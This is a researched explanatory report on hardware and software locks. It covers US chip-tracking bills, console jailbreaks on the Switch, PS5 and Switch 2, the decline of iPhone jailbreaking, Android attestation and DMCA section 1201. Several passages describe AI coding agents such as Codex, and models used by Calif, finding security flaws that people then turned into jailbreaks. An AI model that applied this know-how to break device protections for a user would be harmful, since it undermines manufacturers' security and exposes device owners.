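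Cost seems to be a minor objection. CSIS puts the necessary firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year. Even the highest total is less than 0.3% of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2024. CSIS worries more that foreign buyers will distrust American chips that report on their owners and will look for other suppliers. But supporters say the US could safely sell more chips to countries with a smuggling problem if it could check that the chips stayed there.

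### What Nvidia said, and what it did

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

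Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But it matches a statement that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, that location checks in software are "technically feasible to develop". The association could still be right that nobody has tested them on a global scale. A company can know how to build a location check without knowing how often it will fail, or how easily a hostile government could fool it.

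Nvidia had already built related software called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Nvidia described the software as opt-in, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. An opt-in service can help an honest operator find a missing server, but it is unlikely to catch smugglers, because they can leave it off.

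The company went further on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang began a series of appearances before Congress. Besides the checks on neo-clouds, it would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital, and it said it would support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers. Stepansky calls this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser rules. The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for the change. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip bills had gained momentum after revelations of Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied.

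By then the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the Senate's much larger defence bill. In July it had joined two other chip measures in a proposed amendment to that bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. One of the others, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and so protect the concentrated supply that control through chips depends on. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three.

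Five days later Representative Mike Rogers released the text of the U.S. House's defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld confirm that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass too.

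Foster already wants a stricter rule than a location check, which only reports where a chip is and leaves it working if its owner ignores the result. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The owner would have to get the licence verified before the chip could connect. An unlicensed chip would be much less useful to a smuggler, but the rule would depend on a device lock, and the person with the most reason to break that lock would have the chip in his own building.

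## Can a broken lock be repaired? Evidence from the Switch and the PlayStation 5

Foster's proposed licence would depend on a lock that a chip's owner may want to break, so it matters what the manufacturer can do after someone breaks it. People who think device locks always fail tend to treat the first public break as the end of the manufacturer's control, while those who think a lock only has to hold long enough can treat it as an interruption, provided the manufacturer can repair the flaw and owners install the repair. Hackers have broken the locks on the original Nintendo Switch, the PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2. The makers could repair PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 consoles they had already sold, but not original Switches.

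### The flaw Nintendo could not reach

The original Switch went on sale in March 2017. Hackers soon ran their own programs on consoles with old firmware, using flaws that Nintendo could fix with updates. In April 2018, two groups of researchers separately published a flaw in the boot ROM of the console's main chip, Nvidia's Tegra X1. One of the researchers, Kate Temkin, called her version Fusée Gelée.

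The Tegra has a recovery mode in which it accepts messages over a USB cable before the console's software starts. The boot ROM mishandled some of those messages, so a connected computer could take control of the chip. This happened before the chain of trust had checked any signatures, so none of Nintendo's later checks could help. The owner had to repeat the process at each restart, but needed only a cable and a cheap connector, with no soldering.

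Nintendo couldn't send out a fix because no update can rewrite a boot ROM. Temkin explained that the Tegra's design allows small corrections to that code, but only at the factory, which makes them by burning fuses in the chip. Nintendo started making the correction there, and by July 2018 hackers were finding new consoles on which the exploit failed. In 2019 Nintendo moved to a revised chip with a corrected boot ROM.

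Nintendo had sold 17.8 million Switches by the end of March 2018 and 19.7 million by the end of June, so the flaw affected about 20 million consoles. Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, puts total sales of the original Switch at 157 million. On those figures, roughly one in eight original Switches has a lock that Nintendo can never repair.

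The other seven in eight did not stay secure. From 2020 people could buy modchips that unlocked the later models by disturbing the console chip's voltage, much as the Bliss attack did to the Xbox One. But Nintendo had still raised c, the cost of breaking each further device, from almost nothing to the price of a modchip and the skilled labour of soldering it in.

Walker writes that "vanishingly few" of the owners who could have used the boot ROM flaw did so, but he gives no count of modified consoles, so this is only an impression. His statement that sales of Switch games broke all of Nintendo's records is harder to dismiss. The Switch made a great deal of money even though Nintendo could never repair the flaw.

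Copied games are a separate problem. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) reports that major games for the original Switch often reached emulators, programs that imitate a console on another machine, almost as soon as they went on sale. Once someone has used a console with a broken lock to copy a game, other people can play the copy on a PC without owning a console. For them the copy is like an unlocked film, and it makes little difference how few Switch owners modified their own machines.

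### Sony's updates and the owners who refuse them

The known flaws in the PlayStation 5 have mostly been in software that Sony can update. The first widely reported jailbreak came in October 2022, nearly two years after launch. According to Press Start (2022), hackers built it in days from a researcher's public report, but it worked only on firmware 4.03 or older and could not run pirated games. VGC's *The PS5 has reportedly been jailbroken* explained that this firmware was already a year old and that the method succeeded only about 30% of the time on it.

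The Relapse jailbreak, released in late September 2026, was much more useful. It worked on firmware 7.00 to 13.60, according to WinFuture's *PS5-Update Nr. 4 in sechs Wochen* (2026), and 13.60 had come out that summer (Co, 2026, *PS5 Update 26.05-13.60.00 Released on July 23*). TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that Relapse took less than a minute and ran *Marvel's Wolverine*, a game only two weeks old. Most consoles then in shops still had firmware it worked on.

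Relapse did not work on firmware 14.00, which Sony had released one or two weeks earlier, so the time to repair, counted from publication, was negative. Sony had probably been warned about the flaws before the public knew of them. In early September, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) reported that a hacker known as Jordy had found two flaws and sent them to HackerOne, a company that pays people for reporting flaws privately. HackerOne replied that somebody else had already reported both, so Jordy would get nothing, and he announced that he would publish a jailbreak instead. These were probably the flaws behind Relapse.

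Yet Relapse still works on consoles that have kept the vulnerable firmware, since Sony cannot force an update on a console that stays offline. An owner who does update cannot normally return to the old firmware. Jailbreakers are therefore wary of each new version, and an unopened console with old firmware can be worth more to them than a newer one.

Owners who refuse updates lose some of the console's functions. Zwiezen (2026), in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6*, explains that owners need current firmware to buy anything from Sony's online store. WinFuture reports that some games would not download their own updates without firmware 14.00. Owners also lose online play, and they risk a ban if they reconnect a modified console. They lose more as new games come out, since each may need newer firmware than the last.

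*Grand Theft Auto 6* made the penalty for staying on old firmware unusually large. Its publisher sold it only as a download, and Sony told players they needed firmware 14.23, which came out on 18 November 2026, the day before the game. Anyone who wanted to buy it legally had to accept all of Sony's repairs up to that date. Some players got around the requirement. WinFuture has also reported that modders used a jailbreak to run the game at up to 60 frames a second.

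Sony released four updates in six weeks around the game's launch.

- **14.20, 21 October.** Sony released it after reports that hackers had cracked 14.10. The 14.10 method was apparently never made public. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, found that somebody had a foothold on 14.20 within hours, but only with the limited powers of an ordinary program.
- **14.22, 2 November.** A hacker later claimed to have extracted a game's program file on this version.
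- **14.23, 18 November.** WinFuture notes that it arrived one day after that claim.
- **14.40, 3 December.** The week before, Jordy had told people who wanted a jailbreak not to go past 14.23. He said he had one ready for that version and would release it on 1 January unless Sony fixed the flaw first. Shortly after 14.40 came out he had not yet checked whether it did.

On the day of the last update, VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reported that the available jailbreaks still seemed to work only on older firmware. So Sony had kept the lock on fully updated consoles largely intact, although hackers with private methods may have been further ahead than the public knew. It had also lost control of many consoles whose owners had stopped updating, and it can regain that control only by persuading them to update.

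### The Switch 2

In June 2025 Nintendo launched the Switch 2, which one Hacker News user predicted would still be uncracked in 2035. About 16 months later, on 18 October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid described a jailbreak for it that is, as far as he knows, the first of its kind (*jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid, 2026). The jailbreak uses only software, but the owner needs a computer and has to run it again after every restart.

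The jailbreak also needs a copy of SmileBASIC 4, an obscure program for writing simple games that came out for the original Switch. Hajhamid announced the jailbreak on social media on 22 October. Doolan (2026) reports in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that SmileBASIC had disappeared from Nintendo's online shop by the next morning. TechSpot could not tell whether Nintendo or the developer had removed it, and the Japanese version was still on sale. Most people outside Japan could then use the jailbreak only if they had already bought SmileBASIC. Its removal from the shop contained the problem weeks before Nintendo had a repair.

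By 26 October hackers were copying Switch 2 games. Nintendo released version 23.5.0 on 10 November, 23 days after the date on Hajhamid's post and 19 days after his announcement. The dataminer OatmealDome announced that the update had closed the flaw in the operating system. My Nintendo News' *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak exploit has been patched in new system update* (2026) reproduces OatmealDome's statement that the flaw in SmileBASIC still exists. But fixing the operating system flaw made the rest of the chain nearly useless, because a hacker who gets in through SmileBASIC can no longer "escape" the game and can do little more than the game itself could.

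He expected that people could still copy some cartridge games for a while, presumably because consoles without the update can still run games that don't require it. An update also can't recall a game that somebody has already copied. GamesRadar+'s *As Zelda* linked Nintendo's repair to the appearance of the company's new *Ocarina of Time* remake on PC.

| Break | Console launched | Break made public | Changes to the hardware | Repaired on consoles already sold | Days from publication to repair |
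|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Switch, boot ROM | March 2017 | April 2018 | none, but needs a cable and connector | no | never |
| PlayStation 5, first jailbreak | November 2020 | October 2022 | none | yes, if updated | already repaired |
| PlayStation 5, Relapse | November 2020 | September 2026 | none | yes, if updated | already repaired |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | none | yes, if updated | 19 to 23 |

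The time to a lock's first public break doesn't show whether the break can be repaired. By that measure, the Switch 2 did only slightly better than the original Switch, lasting about three months longer. But its break lasted only about three weeks on consoles that took the update, while the original Switch's break will last as long as the hardware does. Steil's table of hacked consoles doesn't record this difference, so it doesn't show which of his thirteen breaks were permanent.

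### What Codex did and did not do

Hajhamid says OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, played a large but limited part in the Switch 2 jailbreak, although several headlines credited Codex with it. He connected an original Switch and a Switch 2 to equipment that let Codex press the controller buttons and see the screen. He also added a Bluetooth device, made for flicking light switches, to press the Switch 2's power button whenever it crashed. He hoped Codex could then jailbreak the console without him.

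Hajhamid first told Codex to get its own code running on the Switch 2 with the powers of an ordinary program, and he says this "didn't succeed". Codex reported partial success against the console's web browser engine, but it would have had to get past several more protections to do anything useful. TechSpot counts this as the first time Codex jailbroke the Switch 2, but Hajhamid himself claims less.

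Hajhamid then switched to an easier target, SmileBASIC, because hackers had used an earlier version to get into Nintendo's 3DS handheld. Codex found a usable flaw in it. He also had several copies of Codex look for a way into more privileged parts of the system while he examined a different part himself. The whole jailbreak took about two weeks of what he calls substantial effort. Codex took a day to write the modification of *Mario Kart World* that featured in most of the news coverage, which Hajhamid says was just for fun.

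The old Switch also made the new console easier to attack. Hackers already controlled the old Switch's boot ROM through a flaw that Nintendo could not repair in 2018, so eight years later Hajhamid could decrypt and read its programs, including an earlier relative of the system software he was attacking on the new console. Codex could also develop the SmileBASIC attack on the older machine.

### What people suspect about the PlayStation 5

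The evidence that AI sped up the attacks on Sony is weaker. In September Jordy reported another flaw to Sony, this time in the hypervisor, and said he had found it with his "trusty AI clanker machine". Sony paid him $50,000, so the flaw was evidently real, but his own account is the only evidence of how he found it. Andy Nguyen, a security engineer at Google who was bringing Linux to the console, had already found the same flaw. Slashdot's *Developer Abandons 'PS5 Linux' Project After Sony Patches AI-Discovered Exploit* (2026) also cites Jordy's claim that a third, unnamed person found it with AI a few hours after he did.

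WinFuture states as fact that PlayStation hackers now use AI models to look for flaws, which is very likely true of some of them. In *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, Hawking (2026) suspects that AI explains why the jailbreaks have come faster, but admits that nobody can know without talking to the hackers. None of the coverage establishes that AI found the flaws behind Relapse.

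The timing also doesn't show whether AI sped up the work. The biggest game in years was about to come out, which gave hackers more reason to attack the console and Sony more reason to defend it, so both sides might have worked faster that autumn even without AI.

### Who gains when searching gets cheaper

Hawking worries about a future in which a jailbreak follows each new firmware release within hours. A simple model shows when that would matter. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears on average T days after each repair, and the maker then needs R days to repair it. The newest firmware is open for this share of the time:

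R / (T + R)

If T is 180 days and R is 20, the share is 10%. If AI helps hackers cut T to 20 days and the maker still takes 20, the share rises to 50%. But if the maker also cuts R to 2 days, it falls back to about 9%. The share depends on the ratio of T to R, so easier searching does not automatically help attackers.

A maker will probably find it harder to speed up than an attacker will. AI may find and correct the mistake in only minutes, but Sony also has to be sure an update won't ruin any of the 100 million consoles it has shipped. It also needs owners to put up with the downloads. WinFuture ended its report on the fourth update by asking readers whether the updates were annoying them.

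AI also makes it harder for hackers to keep a flaw secret. Nguyen had been keeping the hypervisor flaw secret until after *Grand Theft Auto 6* came out, so that people could update, buy the game and still run Linux. This plan was reasonable when few people could find such a flaw. To use invented numbers, if one rival has a 2% chance of finding it each month, the chance that it stays secret for three months is 0.98^3, or about 94%. If 20 hobbyists with AI tools each have a 5% chance per month, the chance that it stays secret falls to 0.95^60, or about 5%. Jordy gave the same reason for breaking his promise to wait. Once a third person had the flaw, he expected somebody to claim the reward soon.

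The maker benefits when someone rediscovers a flaw and reports it sooner. 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026), which summarises an IGN report, says the hypervisor flaw affected firmware 13.60 to 14.00, so a later version had presumably closed it. Nguyen stopped all his PS5 work and complained that the scene was now full of people "writing hacks they don't even understand". Sony paid only $50,000 for a flaw that one of the best PlayStation hackers had been saving, and it also benefited from his departure without paying for it.

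But rewards usually go only to the first person who reports a flaw. When Jordy came second with his earlier pair of flaws, he had nothing to sell and said he would publish them. If AI lets more people find the same flaws, more finders will go unpaid, and some of them will publish. Publication hurts a maker less if it has already released the repair, as Sony apparently had, because only owners who haven't updated are exposed.

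A maker's best use of AI is probably to search its software for flaws before release. The maker has the source code, while Hajhamid had to guess what many parts of the Switch 2 did because he couldn't read them. The maker also doesn't have to find every flaw, because a modern console jailbreak usually needs a chain of flaws, one for each layer of protection, and removing all the usable flaws in any one layer breaks the chain. Suppose there are three layers with two usable flaws each, and the maker's search has a 70% chance of catching each flaw. Each layer then has a 51% chance of keeping at least one flaw (1 − 0.7^2), and the chance that all three do is about 13% (0.51^3). This assumes that the layers are independent, which is optimistic, since a search that misses a mistake in one layer may miss similar ones in others.

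Neither Sony nor Nintendo has published evidence of how well such a search works on its own consoles. The closest evidence is Codex's failure against the Switch 2's browser engine. Hajhamid guessed that Nintendo's rewards had already drawn many people to look there, and he had more success with a program that an outside developer had written for an older console. A maker that searches only its own code could easily miss flaws in outside developers' programs.

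Attackers can also learn from a repair. By comparing the new software with the old, they may be able to work out what was wrong, as an open AI model did with Firefox's security fixes. The repair protects owners who install it, but it may make the lock easier to break on consoles that haven't been updated. The PlayStation 5 Linux project, for instance, relied on flaws that Sony had already fixed, and it ran on consoles with firmware from 3.00 to 7.61.

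For boot ROMs, when a maker looks for mistakes matters more than how well it looks. Before manufacture, it can use AI to check a few thousand lines of code as thoroughly as it likes, and correcting a mistake costs very little. If it finds the mistake after production has begun, it can correct only the consoles it has yet to build.

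## Why iPhone jailbreaking faded, and what Android shows

Hackers kept finding ways into the PlayStation 5 during 2026, but public jailbreaks for the iPhone had become rare. The first iPhone lasted 11 days before it was jailbroken, according to Steil's table. iOS 26 lasted 326 days, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026), and even then the jailbreak worked only on old models. As with the Xbox One, either the lock got stronger or fewer people wanted to break it. The iPhone offers better evidence than the Xbox One for deciding between these explanations, because the same volunteers have tried to jailbreak phones with different defences.

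### From one-click tools to a long wait

Jailbreaking an iPhone was once easy. In 2010 an owner could do it by opening a website called JailbreakMe on the phone and swiping a slider. According to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026), early users wanted things Apple didn't yet offer, such as video recording. After a tool called evasi0n came out in February 2013, Jay Freeman, who ran the jailbreakers' app store Cydia, told Forbes that people had used it on nearly 7 million devices in four days. That was roughly 1.4% of the approximately 500 million iOS devices Apple had sold by then.

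New jailbreaking tools began arriving less often around iOS 9, in 2015, according to a writer who had used jailbroken devices for 15 years (iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon*). On 23 May 2020, a jailbreak called unc0ver opened the newest version of iOS through a flaw Apple didn't know about. Siguza (2025) describes writing the attack code in *tachy0n*. Apple fixed the flaw nine days later, and nobody released another jailbreak of that kind in the following five years.

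Older iPhones stayed open to jailbreaking because of checkm8, the boot ROM flaw behind the checkra1n jailbreak. A researcher published it in September 2019, and it affects every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X (MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone 4S Through iPhone X*, 2019). Apple had been selling phones without the flaw for a year by then, but it had also just released a cheap iPad, the seventh generation, with one of the older chips. That iPad was the last affected iPhone or iPad to receive major updates, which ended in September 2025 when iPadOS 26 dropped support for it (iDownloadBlog's *iPadOS 26 drops support for iPad (7th generation)*). Apple never repaired checkm8, but after six years no iPhone or iPad with the flaw could run its newest software.

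Another permanent flaw became public in June 2026, when the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a boot ROM exploit for phones sold from 2018 to 2020: the iPhone XS and XR, the iPhone 11 range and the second iPhone SE (iClarified's *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (2026)). The firm sells hacking tools to governments and didn't explain why it had given this one away, according to IntoMobile's *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door to an iPhone jailbreak* (2026). By August nobody had turned it into a standalone jailbreak that owners could use.

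### What Dopamine 3.0 opened

On 7 August 2026, the German developer Lars Fröder released Dopamine 3.0, the first public jailbreak for iOS 26. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), updated the same day, lists what owners could then jailbreak.

| iPhone | First sold | Newest iOS version with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 8, X | 2017 | 16.7.16 |
| XS, XR | 2018 | 18.7.1 |
| 11, SE (2nd generation) | 2019–2020 | 26.0.1 |
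| 12, 13, 14, 15 | 2020–2023 | 17.3.1 |
| 16, 17 | 2024–2025 | none |

Jailbreaking had therefore not ended, although iDownloadBlog's writer had declared a year earlier that it had. But few people who had kept their phones up to date could use the new tool. Apple replaced iOS 26.0.1 in November 2025 and iOS 17.3.1 in March 2024. An owner who had updated since then normally couldn't go back, because Apple's server no longer approved the old versions. Dopamine also stops working at each restart until the owner reopens its app.

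Oddly, the table shows that a phone from 2019 can be jailbroken on much newer software than one from 2023. NewReleases' *github opa334/Dopamine 3.0*, a copy of the developer's notes, attributes this to SPTM, a monitor in newer iPhones that controls how the phone's memory is mapped, even after an attacker has taken over the kernel. Dopamine's developers had no way past it on iOS 17.4 or later.

This is close to the test that the Xbox One couldn't provide. The same developers, with the same purpose, failed where the defences were stronger. Lack of interest can't easily explain that pattern, since if anything more people would want to jailbreak a newer phone. However, a bypass for a newer phone is also worth more money, which gives anyone who finds one a reason to keep it private.

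### How Apple made flaws harder to use

Most jailbreaks begin with a mistake in how the kernel manages memory. The flaw that unc0ver used let the kernel release the same small block of memory twice. After the first release, the attacker filled the block with his own data. The kernel then released it again and gave it to something else, so two objects occupied the same memory and changing one altered the other.

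Before iOS 14, the kernel grouped memory blocks by size, not by content, so an attacker could get his data to overlap with one of the kernel's own records and forge that record. Siguza explains that almost every exploit targeted the same kind of record, so a newcomer who had a new flaw could copy the second half of the attack from published code.

In September 2020, iOS 14 separated data that users control from the kernel's own objects. It also stopped reusing an address for a different kind of object until the phone restarted. Apple then began to protect the objects attackers had used in earlier exploits. Siguza wrote that Apple no longer just patches bugs: "they patch strategies now". A method of exploiting flaws soon became more valuable than a flaw, and people who had such a method stopped publishing it.

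Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, makes the processor check how programs use protected memory. The phone gives each 16-byte piece of this memory one of 16 tags and puts the same tag in the pointer, the number a program uses to find that memory. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ. When a program releases memory, the phone changes its tag so that the old pointer no longer works. An attacker who had to guess one tag would succeed 1 time in 16. An attack that needed three correct guesses in a row would work 1 time in 4,096, and most failures would cause a crash.

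MIE can't be why jailbreaking faded, because it arrived five years after the last surprise jailbreak release. The iPhone 16 doesn't have MIE, and nobody had published a jailbreak for that phone either. If hardware and software defences explain the decline, the work Apple began with iOS 14 was probably the main cause.

MIE does not stop every attacker either. In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced an attack on a Mac with the same protection. The firm found the flaws on 25 April with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and had a working exploit by 1 May. The attack lets someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the machine. Calif says that Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they were familiar types, but that getting past MIE required human experts.

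### What a flaw is worth

A developer who finds a way into an iPhone can give it to jailbreakers, report it to Apple for a reward or sell it. Selling became lucrative. The exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a jailbreak that worked from a web page, and $2 million in 2019 for one that needed no action by the phone's user. In 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, advertised $5–7 million for a full iPhone attack. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in late 2025, with bonuses that could take it past $5 million.

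A jailbreak developer gives up less money than these prices suggest, because a jailbreaker has the owner's help and needs only part of the attack a spy would need to get into a stranger's phone from a distance. In May 2020 Zerodium had received so many flaws of the kind jailbreaks use that it stopped buying them for two or three months. unc0ver released one for free the same month. Four months later iOS 14 made such flaws much harder to exploit, so Apple's defences may be part of the reason prices are high.

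iDownloadBlog's writer thinks Apple's rewards soaked up the flaws that jailbreakers needed, and that Apple hired many of the people who could find them. Other companies hired them too. Fröder works for Cellebrite Labs, part of a company that sells phone-extraction tools to police forces, as he told the audience in Fröder (2025), in *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025*. He still gives Dopamine away, so a job in the industry doesn't always end a developer's public work. Siguza, who published little for years, mentions rumours that somebody had "bought my silence" and denies them, saying that life got in the way.

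The best evidence for this explanation is the leak of two spyware kits, Coruna and DarkSword. In January 2026, before the leak, ios.cfw.guide listed no jailbreak for any iPhone from the XS onward running iOS 16.6 or later. Coruna, a commercial product, contained a complete attack on iOS 17, from the web browser to the kernel (Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*). In March, Fröder added DarkSword's kernel exploit to a test version of Dopamine (NewReleases' *github opa334/Dopamine 2.5b1*). Volunteers wrote the additional bypasses that Dopamine 3.0 needed.

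So the exploits had existed, and at least some developers were ready to use them once they could get them. A shortage of public exploits had held them back more than a lack of interest. But the leak also hurt jailbreakers. ios.cfw.guide's *Installing Dopamine (PlumeImpactor)* explains that Apple released an update for some older devices to close the flaw Dopamine had relied on for those devices, because a spyware chain had used the same flaw.

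### What owners no longer need

Many people once jailbroke their phones for features that Apple now supplies. iDownloadBlog's writer mentions widgets, a customisable Lock Screen and more freedom to arrange the Home Screen. He no longer uses a jailbroken phone every day. When MacRumors reported the release of Dopamine 3.0, the most popular reader comment asked whether people were still jailbreaking.

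Regulators have provided another substitute for jailbreaking. In March 2024, to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple began allowing other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple still checks and signs the apps in those stores, so owners gained a wider choice of stores but not complete control of their phones. *La renaissance du jailbreak* (Bada, 2026) asks who still needs a jailbreak now that the EU has partly opened up the iPhone.

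The EU rules are an unlikely cause of the decline, which began years earlier and also happened outside Europe. Apple's new features are harder to rule out. iOS 14 added Home Screen widgets and also reorganised the kernel's memory, so owners had less reason to jailbreak just as jailbreaking became more difficult.

These causes also reinforced one another. When fewer jailbreaks came out, fewer people wrote add-ons for them, which made jailbreaking less worthwhile. Apple's defences probably started the decline and its new features made it last, but nobody has published counts of jailbroken phones that could confirm this.

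### Who can still get in

Apple said in 2025 that the only system-wide attacks it saw against iPhones came from mercenary spyware, which uses "exploit chains that cost millions of dollars" against very few people (quoted by Willison, 2025). If a government paid $5 million for such a chain and used it on 50 people, to take invented numbers, it would spend $100,000 a person. A government may accept that for an important target, but almost no phone owner would pay it to install unapproved apps.

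Yet using the chain on another phone would cost very little (c in the earlier cost formula is close to zero), so a buyer who has paid F could share it with ordinary owners. Buyers keep it secret because Apple would fix the flaws if it saw them. The developer of unc0ver told VICE in 2020 that iPhones were getting more secure because Apple learned from public jailbreaks. The buyers' secrecy preserves Apple's control over apps for most customers, but it doesn't protect a journalist whose government has bought the exploit.

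Not every company in the business has such a chain. Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, wrote that without an exploit for iOS 26 it had no low-level access (Elcomsoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*).

At a conference in Paris in October 2026, a small team from Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, something people usually associate with spyware makers. WinFuture describes it as the first untethered jailbreak on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. AI models, including some of Anthropic's, had helped the team understand Apple's code and look for mistakes.

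Later that month Calif jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo within hours of its release but did not publish a tool (GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026)). AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) added that no tool for users would follow and that iOS 27.2 would close the flaws. In November, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported that hackers had shown a jailbreak that persisted after an update to iOS 27.2, even with Lockdown Mode, Apple's protection against spyware, turned on. Both reports could be right if the update blocks new jailbreaks but doesn't remove existing ones.

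The usual measure of how long a lock lasts is the time to its first public break, but it is unclear how to apply this to the iPhone Duo. Researchers broke it on the first day, yet its owners still can't jailbreak it. If Calif had published its method, owners could have jailbroken current iPhones for the first time in years, at least until they updated them. Whether the public can jailbreak iPhones now depends partly on what a few skilled people choose to do with their discoveries, and AI is likely to increase the number of people who can make them.

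### Android phones that owners may open

Some Android makers let owners replace the operating system without having to break the phone's security. On a Google Pixel bought without a carrier's restrictions, the owner turns on a setting and runs a command from a computer. The phone erases its data and then accepts other software. Someone who installs GrapheneOS can lock the phone again, so that it checks GrapheneOS's signature at each start instead of Google's.

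Other makers have become stricter. Huawei stopped giving out unlocking codes in 2018. Xiaomi makes owners apply through an account, and since January 2025 it has allowed each account to unlock only one phone a year. Samsung has long blocked unlocking on its US models, and in 2025 users found that its One UI 8 software had removed the option in other countries too.

Google is also tightening its rules for apps from outside its store. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps before people could install them normally on certified Android phones, meaning those that come with Google's own apps and services. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the requirement to other countries from 2027. After complaints, Google promised to let experienced users install unregistered apps. The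 process it described in March 2026 includes a one-day wait, meant to stop scammers who pressure victims over the phone. Firmware that Google has not certified doesn't have to enforce these rules.

People who want full control of a phone can therefore buy a Pixel instead of looking for flaws in an iPhone, which may be another reason why fewer people work on iPhone jailbreaks. But owners who replace Android often face a different control. Many banking apps use Google's Play Integrity service, a form of attestation that checks whether a phone is genuine and runs certified software. A GrapheneOS phone can be secure and still fail this check because Google has not certified its software.

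### When the server does the refusing

This kind of check leaves the owner free to run any software on the phone, but it makes him choose between his own software and the bank's service, much as a console ban makes a player choose between copied games and online play. The check is effective because the bank can withhold a service he needs. A photo editor that works offline doesn't depend on a comparable service, so an owner who controls the phone can usually remove the check from the app.

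Some owners fake the report with attestation keys that hackers have extracted from poorly protected models and shared online. A modified phone can use one of these keys to pass as unmodified. Others can copy this break, but Google can respond without access to the modified phone. It publishes a list of cancelled keys, and servers that check the list reject any report signed with one. Sony could not do this when hackers obtained its PlayStation 3 signing key, because the consoles did the checking themselves.

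Cancelling a key can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Android's rules had manufacturers share each key among many phones, with 100,000 as the suggested number, so that apps couldn't use the keys to track individuals. If hackers extract the key from one of those phones, Google must either tolerate the forgeries or make up to 99,999 honest owners fail the check. Newer phones avoid much of this by fetching short-lived certificates from Google's servers, so Google can refuse to renew one phone's certificate without affecting the others.

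Apple may also have used a server to stop a jailbreak. Martin (2026), in *Jailbreak iOS 27*, reports a developer's claim that Apple did this in October to disable a promising iOS 27 exploit. If the claim is right, Apple could act without waiting for owners to install an update. Sony could not do this with PlayStation 5 consoles that stayed offline.

Server checks also make Google's app rules harder to escape. An Android owner can avoid developer verification by installing uncertified firmware, and unlike an iPhone owner, he doesn't need to find a flaw in the phone to do it. But his bank may then reject the phone. Exploiting a flaw to make the phone appear certified won't help if the bank's server can detect the forgery. How many people this affects depends on how many banks and app developers choose to use the check.

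## When the law relies on the device

A bank can refuse to deal with a modified phone, but much of what people do with a phone, console or printer needs no server's approval. For those uses, a government can back up a weak lock by punishing people who break it. It can also require manufacturers to add a lock, so that the device enforces a rule on its owner. Either way, the law works best against people the authorities can identify and locate, which is usually hard to do with private owners.

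### What section 1201 forbids

The main American law against breaking digital locks is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998. Its central ban, as quoted in IP Update's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* (2024), is on acts that "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. A console's software is copyrighted, so an owner can break this law without copying any games. Other clauses forbid making or selling tools for circumvention. Breaking section 1201 wilfully and for profit is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

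Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts certain uses from the ban, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, and the next review is due in 2027. Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* lists the devices that owners may jailbreak: smartphones, tablets, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers.

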